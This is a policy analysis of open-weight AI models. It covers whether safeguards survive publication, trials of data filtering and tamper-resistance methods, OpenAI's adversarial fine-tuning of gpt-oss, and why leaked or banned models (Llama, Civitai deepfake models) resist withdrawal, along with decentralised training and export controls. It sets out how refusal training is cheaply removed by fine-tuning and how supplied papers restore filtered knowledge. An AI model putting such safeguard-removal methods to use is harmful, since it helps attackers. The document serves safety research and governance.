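A better trial would give one group web search, a second group a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third group an open model without safeguards. The difference between the first and third groups would be the full uplift, and the difference between the second and third would be how much openness adds. Each group would need several hundred people, some with relevant training, because the effect on Zhang's radicalised microbiologist may differ greatly from the effect on a beginner. Researchers would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and repeat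 the trial as models improve.

Better records of real cases would help at least as much. For each case, investigators could publish whether the model was open or closed, who was running it, and whether its safeguards had been removed. They could also say what the attacker obtained from it and whether the same material was easy to find elsewhere. Thirty cases with these details would be more useful than a hundred without them. Police would need to search seized computers for downloaded models, because otherwise the records would continue to overrepresent closed services.

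Researchers could look for changes in cyberattacks after each major open release. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and the rise that the NCSC observed began in September. The timing suggests a link, but new hacking tools were also spreading. If companies that investigate breaches recorded which models attackers used, researchers could see whether attackers adopted new open models within weeks and whether the total number of attacks then rose. They could also check what happened when a closed provider shut down illegal resellers. If most of the resellers' customers moved to open models and continued their attacks, open weights would be undermining a control that otherwise worked. If the attacks fell and stayed down, open models would be a weaker substitute than their test scores suggest.

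## Whether safeguards can survive in a published model

Open models would add less to what attackers can do if their safeguards still worked after publication. The company behind a closed model can filter requests and answers, block users and correct mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. People have downloaded that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues' review of open technical problems.

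Someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out and retrain the model, so only safeguards built into the weights have any chance of lasting. The usual one is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people have repeatedly undone it at low cost. Lawful users can also weaken it by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

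Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make that training expensive. Tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard holds against someone who has the model's weights, is therefore a matter of degree. Refusal training holds up poorly because the model still contains the knowledge it is trained to withhold. Researchers have had more success with models that never acquired that knowledge.

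### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Before this stage, a developer can delete documents on a dangerous subject from the text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their software checked every document against a list of specialist terms and kept those that contained fewer than two. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then examine the rest and keep the harmless ones. This second check used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the main model. The strictest version skipped it and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main training phase and 9 per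 cent from the final one.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of these subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated ones. However, they left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general ability because these overlapped with the filtered material. The tests could therefore have missed a considerable loss of usefulness to vaccine researchers.

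Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models held up for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the other safeguards.

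O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. They expect finding suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than computing, and note that the biology documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker might not need all of that material, and a group that retrained the model could give it to everyone else.

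Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing material. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper along with each question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this in models that had not been altered further. No combination of defences they tested withstood further training and supplied material at the same time.

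The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable if the answer is in one paper, but less so if the user needs help choosing between fifty papers or applying them to a particular problem. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and a model with knowledge of a subject may have the same advantage over one without it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

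### A finer filter

Deleting whole documents from the training data discards useful text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving related knowledge of biology.

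The researchers' largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered model did little better than chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology and none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, so filtering need not interfere with refusal training.

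The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of training a model from the start, so it doesn't show how much training an attacker, who starts with a finished model, would need to restore the knowledge. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford measured how much further training brought a model's medical knowledge up to the unfiltered model's level. A model filtered by token needed about 13 times as much as a model treated with a leading method for making trained models forget a subject, while a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much.

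The second result is much less encouraging than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported for the same basic approach. The two teams filtered different subjects, used different measures and compared filtering with different safeguards, so the results do not contradict each other, but they make it risky to quote a single number for how well filtering works. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

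### Where filtering does not work

OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material when it trained gpt-oss, and cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving the amount of text on a subject is much milder than trying to remove it all, so this is weak evidence against thorough filtering. It does show that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data means little unless the developer says what it removed and tests the result.

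Filtering also seems to work best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, such as the conditions for a laboratory procedure, and badly on general behaviour such as abusiveness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Hacking is harder still, because the same knowledge is used to find a flaw and to repair it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. The best-tested defence therefore applies mainly to biology, while the best evidence that criminals benefit from open models concerns cyberattacks.

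Even in biology, a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed, according to Thinking Machines, which calls filtering a research question rather than an established solution. Scale AI reports that specialised biology models can retain knowledge in their hidden layers despite safeguards, and that common techniques can recover it.

The experiments so far used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models and more than 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest. A large model may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, and nobody yet knows whether larger models need stricter filters. Finding out is expensive, because a developer may have to train a model for months before discovering that its filter failed.

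### Training a model to resist later changes

Other researchers try to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In 2024 a team led by Rishub Tamirisa introduced TAR (tamper-attack resistance). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. The team hoped that removing the safeguards would eventually cost attackers more than training a new model.

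Developers of safeguards meant to resist hostile fine-tuning often reported that their methods could withstand thousands of steps of it. When other researchers tested these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The developers had usually tried a limited range of attacks, and a defence trained against one attack may do nothing against another.

Hossain and colleagues tested the 2024 methods and several successors in the same way. They applied nine kinds of modification to 21 models, five of which had added defences, and generally tried 40 settings for each. They scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning,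 because a compliant model that has lost those abilities is of little use to an attacker.

Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model from about 0.88 to 0.76, but the protected model got only about 18 per cent of the general questions right, compared with 45 per cent without protection. Few people would choose to download a model with that loss of accuracy. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format.

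The researchers then applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models of about eight billion parameters:

| Defence | Effect on harmful answers after an attack | Cost to useful abilities |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Average score fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two | Large in the version its inventors released |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Average score still 0.70 or more | General test score on Llama models fell from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent |
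| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average score within 0.04 of the unprotected model on two of the three models | Varied |

The defences did better against a weaker attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster method for this attack, one model's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a hospital fine-tune a model without weakening its refusals, but it offers little protection against a criminal, who has no reason to use the weaker attack.

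Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on unprotected models of 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them as easy to alter as the small ones. They did not test models with filtered training data, so their results do not count against those of O'Brien and colleagues. Together, the two sets of results suggest that it is much harder to hide knowledge a model already has than to prevent the model from learning it.

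More ambitious safeguards are further from use. For example, developers might encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved hardware, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this on a model near the frontier.

### Publishing a less capable model

A developer can also keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. Users cannot unlock an ability that the weights do not contain, so this approach does not depend on a safeguard surviving. It may also limit the damage when someone removes the safeguards, because Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing them increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

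A weaker model is worse at everything, so a hospital or a small software company loses useful abilities when an attacker loses dangerous ones, whereas a good filter removes only the dangerous ones. Some researchers are trying to avoid this problem by concentrating selected abilities in separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer could withhold those parts and publish the rest. So far they have done this only at small scale.

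Users may also be able to offset some of a model's weakness by training it further in one field, connecting it to a search engine or giving it better tools. A developer that relies on its model being weak therefore has to find out how capable others could make it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of an attacker, using the company's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

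The researchers trained one version of the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They trained a second to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and a third to solve hacking challenges. They compared the biology and hacking versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and the biology version also with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

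| Test | Result for the most dangerous version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point above o3 and comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3, level with the three open models, above human experts |
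| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts, clearly above the three open models |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

Refusals are a poor guide to what an open model can do. On the long-answer test, the version that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious training, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

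The training improved the model's hacking much less. The model had not been refusing those tasks before the training, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live network would probably set off an alarm.

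OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used these results to judge whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. An internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own methods had not raised the model to that level. The company also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already did about as well on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish, along with other considerations.

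The test was unusually thorough for its time, and some of its flaws made gpt-oss look worse than it was. For example, OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests and found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

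Other flaws made the results too reassuring. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so the results do not show how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could do. Falling below o3 is also limited reassurance, because the public could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI could monitor.

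### Who has repeated the test

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss's documents reported a test of what someone could do by altering the model. Developers may have done work they did not describe, but outsiders cannot rely on undisclosed tests.

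That survey dates from October 2025. Thinking Machines, which released its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026), has since published a comparable test, which Inkling and Inkling-Small also passed. The company had held back Inkling-Small's weights while it finished testing (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

The Inkling test seems to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply with harmful requests, but not training them to excel at biology or hacking. It also reports its results in words, without scores, so other researchers cannot judge how close the models came to a dangerous level. However, FAR.AI, one of its outside testers, did look for weapons-related and hacking abilities. The company also acknowledges that its methods will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

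### What result would justify confidence

A developer could try to show that its model is not dangerous even after a capable attacker has done their best to make it so. Or it could accept that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards and try to show that nobody with realistic resources can remove them. The evidence so far supports only the first argument. No published defence has held up well enough against independent attack to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Filtering comes closest, but it works by keeping the model itself from being dangerous, at least for a while, so it supports the first argument rather than the second.

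For the first argument to be convincing, the testers would have to match the best-funded attacker likely to share the results. They would need full access to the weights, good tools, and time to train the model for the dangerous task. They should also let the model consult relevant documents, because further training combined with such documents defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Some testers should come from outside the company, because outsiders have often broken defences that their inventors thought were strong. The developer should describe the imagined attacker in advance, as Zhang proposes. The altered model should then fall short of the danger threshold by more than the margin of error.

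Claims that a safeguard cannot be removed need much more evidence than a few dozen failed attempts to remove it. Suppose that each serious attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. Forty attempts would all fail about 67 per cent of the time, so a developer could easily conclude that the safeguard was sound. If people made 1,000 attempts after publication, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and whoever managed it could post the result for others. The number of training steps a safeguard survives is also less informative than the full cost of removing it, including data and expertise.

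Both arguments become less certain over time because people find better ways to retrain a published model and better tools to connect it to, even though the published weights stay the same. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed one on a different simulated network. Newer models can help people write better tools for gpt-oss or produce better data for retraining it, although Kimi K3's success does not make gpt-oss itself dangerous.

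Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, design, tools or release. If the model is already public, a bad result can still warn defenders and influence the next release. The original test should therefore leave a safety margin for improvements that attackers are likely to make while the model is still worth using. Nobody has worked out how large that margin should be. Open models trail closed ones by only three to eight months, so relying on a narrow pass for more than a few months without retesting with the latest tools would be unwise.

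A finding that a model poses no marginal risk, because it adds nothing to what existing open models can do, will usually remain true, since later releases make the model less important. But the finding does not apply to the developer's next model, and it does not address how small risks can add up. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. Developers would then need safeguards that nobody has yet built, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats.

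## Why published models and code are hard to withdraw

A developer may want to withdraw a published model that proves dangerous. If the model is closed, the developer can switch it off, even if other people rely on it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) identified 20,575 scientific papers that used closed models from the major providers. For 1,348 of them, the providers had shut down every closed model the paper used by June 2026, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

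In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, an open model, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Copies, hosts and altered versions

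A copy of a weights file works as well as the original. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts model weights with the Chinese equipment that the United States has been removing from rural phone networks. That work is unfinished after six years, and its approved cost has reached $4.98 billion, but workers can at least find a radio and take it down. With a published model, the government may not know who has a copy.

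Removing a model from one repository also leaves copies on others, which may be in different countries. The best data on this come from image generators. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight repositories for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that repositories prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. They found 23,947, counting separate versions and copies. About 41 per cent had mirrors on other sites. About 12 per cent were still available through CivArchive after their original site had banned them. CivArchive is an index that links to files stored elsewhere and publishes no content policy. The 12 per cent is a share of all the models found, and the search would have missed any that had vanished everywhere, so the figure does not show what proportion of banned models survive.

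A repository can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or quantised version of a model does not match the original. Developers can put a watermark, or hidden identifying signal, in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, quantising or merging models can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether the models are related. One comparison takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models each day.

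Deleting a published model does not remove the versions that others have already made from it. Uploaders often state which model they started from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used information from Hugging Face to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. However, someone hiding a model's origin can leave that information out. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 models from which people had made others. Of these, 1,612 were no longer on the site, although their descendants still appeared in the family trees. More than 5 per cent of language models were at least five modifications away from the original.

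Private use leaves no record that a company can check. A repository can count downloads but not how many people passed the file on or deleted it, so nobody could confirm that a withdrawal was complete.

Open-source software is also hard to withdraw because a project may have no single owner. Volunteers and companies in several countries write programs such as the ArduPilot autopilot, and each programmer normally has a full copy of the code and its history. If the maintainers shut the project down, someone else can continue it under another name. Hosting sites do remove code, mostly after copyright complaints. TorrentFreak (2024) reports that GitHub took down 20,517 projects in 2023, or roughly one in 20,000, but these removals did not affect copies stored elsewhere.

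### Size and who can run a model

A model's size determines how easily people can copy and run it. Eight bits make one byte, so the calculation is:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantising it to 4 bits cuts this to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop to store and run. The table gives the same calculation for larger models and the time needed to download each 4-bit version over a 100-megabit home connection.

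| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes |
| Largest Llama model of February 2023 | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB | 43 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 31 hours |

Real files are slightly larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling numbers and usually keep some weights at higher precision. Local AI Master lists the 4-bit version of K2.6 at about 520 gigabytes, and K3's files total 1.56 terabytes. A host that removes a model of K3's size within an hour could stop most home users from completing the download, but a company with a 10-gigabit connection would need only about 20 minutes.

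K3 is cheap to store, but running it normally means holding all its weights in fast memory. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* points out that most people could not do this on a MacBook. Vast.ai, which rents out graphics chips, says a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can run K3. Most individuals could not buy such a server, but they can rent one for a few hours or use an inference provider.

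Several people can also combine their computers to run a model. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that splits a model across machines in different places. Thirteen computers, each with 128 gigabytes of suitable memory, could just hold K3's weights, before allowing for working space, though slow connections between them would slow its answers. An organised group could do this more easily than an individual.

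Cloud companies and inference providers could still partly withdraw K3 by refusing to run it. Moonshot has some influence over them because, as Sharma notes, K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Neither measure would affect someone running a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

Dependence on rented machines also affects lawful users. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that most people may be unable to use an openly licensed system because the computing power and expertise it requires are concentrated elsewhere.

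### The Llama leak of 2023

Meta tried to restrict access to the first Llama models, but they leaked. On 24 February 2023 it offered four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to all four on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

The link used BitTorrent, which lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models would take up 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection could download in a little over five hours. Everyone who finished could then supply others. CyberScoop found that several torrents soon offered the model, and that someone had requested on Meta's GitHub page that a link to one be added there.

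People also put the models on ordinary websites, and Meta asked those sites to remove them. At Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that the site was investigating one of Meta's requests and invited both sides to comment publicly. Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a repository called llama-dl in a notice dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. GitHub processed the notice against the entire network of 403 repositories because Meta said that most or all of the copies made from llama-dl were infringing too.

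GitHub users can contest a DMCA takedown, and on 31 March someone sent a counter-notice arguing that Meta had no copyright in the weights. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts legal action.

Meta's requests removed hundreds of easily found copies and links, but not the torrents or the copies on private computers. Without download figures from before and after the removals, nobody can tell how many people the removals kept from getting the models. The case is stronger evidence of the limits of restricted release, since Meta approved applicants individually and a single leak still made the models public.

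### Training without a large data centre

A model is even harder to withdraw if no single developer is responsible for it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, which one organisation coordinates across distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes computers without a central organisation to coordinate them.

Distance is a problem because the computers have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes some text, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges the results with the others after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

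Participants can avoid most of this traffic by training separately for many steps before sharing their combined changes. They can also send only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent took 14 bits, 12 for its position and 2 for its value. This shrank each block of 4,096 changes from 131,072 bits (4,096 × 32) to 896 (64 × 14), a reduction of about 146 times.

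Another method divides the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and gave each participant only one. Over 40 days, 330 computers, most with consumer graphics chips, joined and left freely. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on data-centre chips in one place. No participant held the complete weights, so a model trained this way might be harder to leak than an ordinary one. But if participants could keep it running without the company that started it, it would also be harder to shut down.

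Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, was the largest decentralised training run at the time. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the previous record holder, Consilience 40B. Lidin and colleagues compared both with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

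| Model | Parameters | Training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 24.2 per cent |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.1 per cent |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 65.6 per cent |

Covenant-72B was a large improvement on Consilience, but it only matched a model nearly three years older. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, by the common estimate of six per parameter per token. That is within the range of the largest decentralised runs of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional runs.

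These projects also depend on companies more than the word "decentralised" suggests. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and participants exchanged updates through storage from the American company Cloudflare. In the Agora run, Pluralis Research operated the service that admitted new computers. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had coordinated its run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant's founder called the promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie". A government could pressure any of these companies, though probably not every participant.

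Some researchers expect decentralised training to undermine controls based on large data centres, which governments can find and monitor. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) calls decentralised training a direct attack on the computing bottleneck that makes such controls possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. It adds that within a decade governments could become unable to detect the largest runs if decentralised training continues to scale.

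The trend in decentralised training is less alarming so far. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can assemble enough chips this decade. Covenant-72B was not 20 times larger than the biggest decentralised runs of 2025, so growth may already have slowed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found early results promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan for a much larger model, but by August the same part of the network had produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I*, with 10 billion parameters.

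Data-centre controls can therefore cover the training of the strongest models, but they are much less useful against people who modify a published model. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project in which more than 800 computers helped to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A criminal group that can download K3 also has little reason to train its own version of Covenant-72B.

### What removal achieves

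Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image models, offers the closest thing to a test of whether published models can be withdrawn. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models there for making images of particular celebrities, which together had almost 15 million downloads. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

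If those 5,000 models came from the 34,000, only about 15 per cent reappeared on Hugging Face. But they may have included the most popular models, and others probably went elsewhere. Committed users can move quickly. Wang and colleagues saw a sudden mass transfer of models to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier version of its rules.

Even so, removing models from a large site takes away the search results and instructions that lead casual users to them. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, so a small obstacle may deter them. Removal also takes away any encouragement the site gave to the models' makers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that Civitai had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models, which encouraged them to make more.

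*Video Deepfake Abuse* supports this argument with a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined people could still find the pirated copies. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy a legal one, while someone who wants a model without safeguards has no lawful substitute and may keep looking.

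None of this research tracks downloads of the same models before and after removal. To measure the effect of removal, researchers would need a model's monthly downloads from the original site beforehand and from every copy they could find afterwards. If downloads fell from 1,000 a month to 200 across all the remaining sites, removal would have prevented up to 80 per cent of them. The true reduction would be smaller because this count would miss torrents and private sharing. Repositories already have much of this information and could publish it.

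A fall in downloads would be weak evidence that terrorists or professional criminals had stopped obtaining a model. Removal is most useful against them in the first few hours, before many people have downloaded it.

Models that nobody can withdraw still become less important as better ones appear. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, less than five months after the first Llama leaked, and people then had little reason to seek out the older weights. Sharma observes that countries using Chinese open models depend on the models' developers for the next release, because the weights they already have do not improve on their own.

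People may keep using an old model if its successor lacks an ability they want. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images from the training data for version 2 in late 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found 37,075 modified versions of the first generation tagged as sexual or otherwise explicit on Civitai, but only 186 of the second. Other differences between the two generations may have contributed to this gap, but publishing a safer successor did not make people abandon the original.

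As a model ages, some of its dangers also shrink more than others. An old model contains no information about recent software, and companies will have fixed many of the flaws it could find, although better tools may partly make up for this. Biological knowledge stays accurate much longer. A correct explanation of how to grow a virus will still be correct in ten years, so a model that can reliably give one could remain dangerous for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

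## What laws can reach

Governments cannot recall every copy of a published model, but they can regulate the people and companies involved with it. They might require a developer to get permission before publishing, forbid a cloud company to run the model, or imprison someone who uses it in an attack. Most such rules bind organisations that authorities can find and penalise. A criminal who already has the weights will usually ignore the rules, so they hinder him only if someone else's compliance does, as when a cloud company refuses to run the model for him.

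### Export controls and published files

An export control is a law requiring permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on dual-use technology. Its rules generally exclude published software, meaning software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Because of this exclusion, a company may need a licence to send a controlled program privately to one foreign customer, but it can usually publish the same program for everyone, including that customer.

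President Biden's administration kept the exclusion in January 2025, when it first extended export controls to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) limited the new control to certain advanced closed-weight models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) puts the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including any fine-tuning, and notes that an open model's exemption could depend on the terms of its licence.

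Most altered versions of open models were exempt too. According to the National Law Review, a version lost its exemption only if its further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Even the minimum threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ is about 50 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, the decentralised training run of March 2026, so hardly any non-state actor would have come near it.

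The control on closed models also loosened whenever someone published a bigger open one, because it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed models below that size without a licence. This exemption makes more sense for keeping an advantage over foreign rivals, who could download the open model anyway, than for protecting against misuse.

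The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with its new requirements until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS promised another regulation to formalize the rescission. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

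The rule would have bound only companies with large closed models, even if BIS had enforced it. Just Security predicts that export limits on open models would be porous and favors matching the form of release to each model's risk. Export controls also don't address misuse by Americans within the United States.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. An analysis in Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Officials acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

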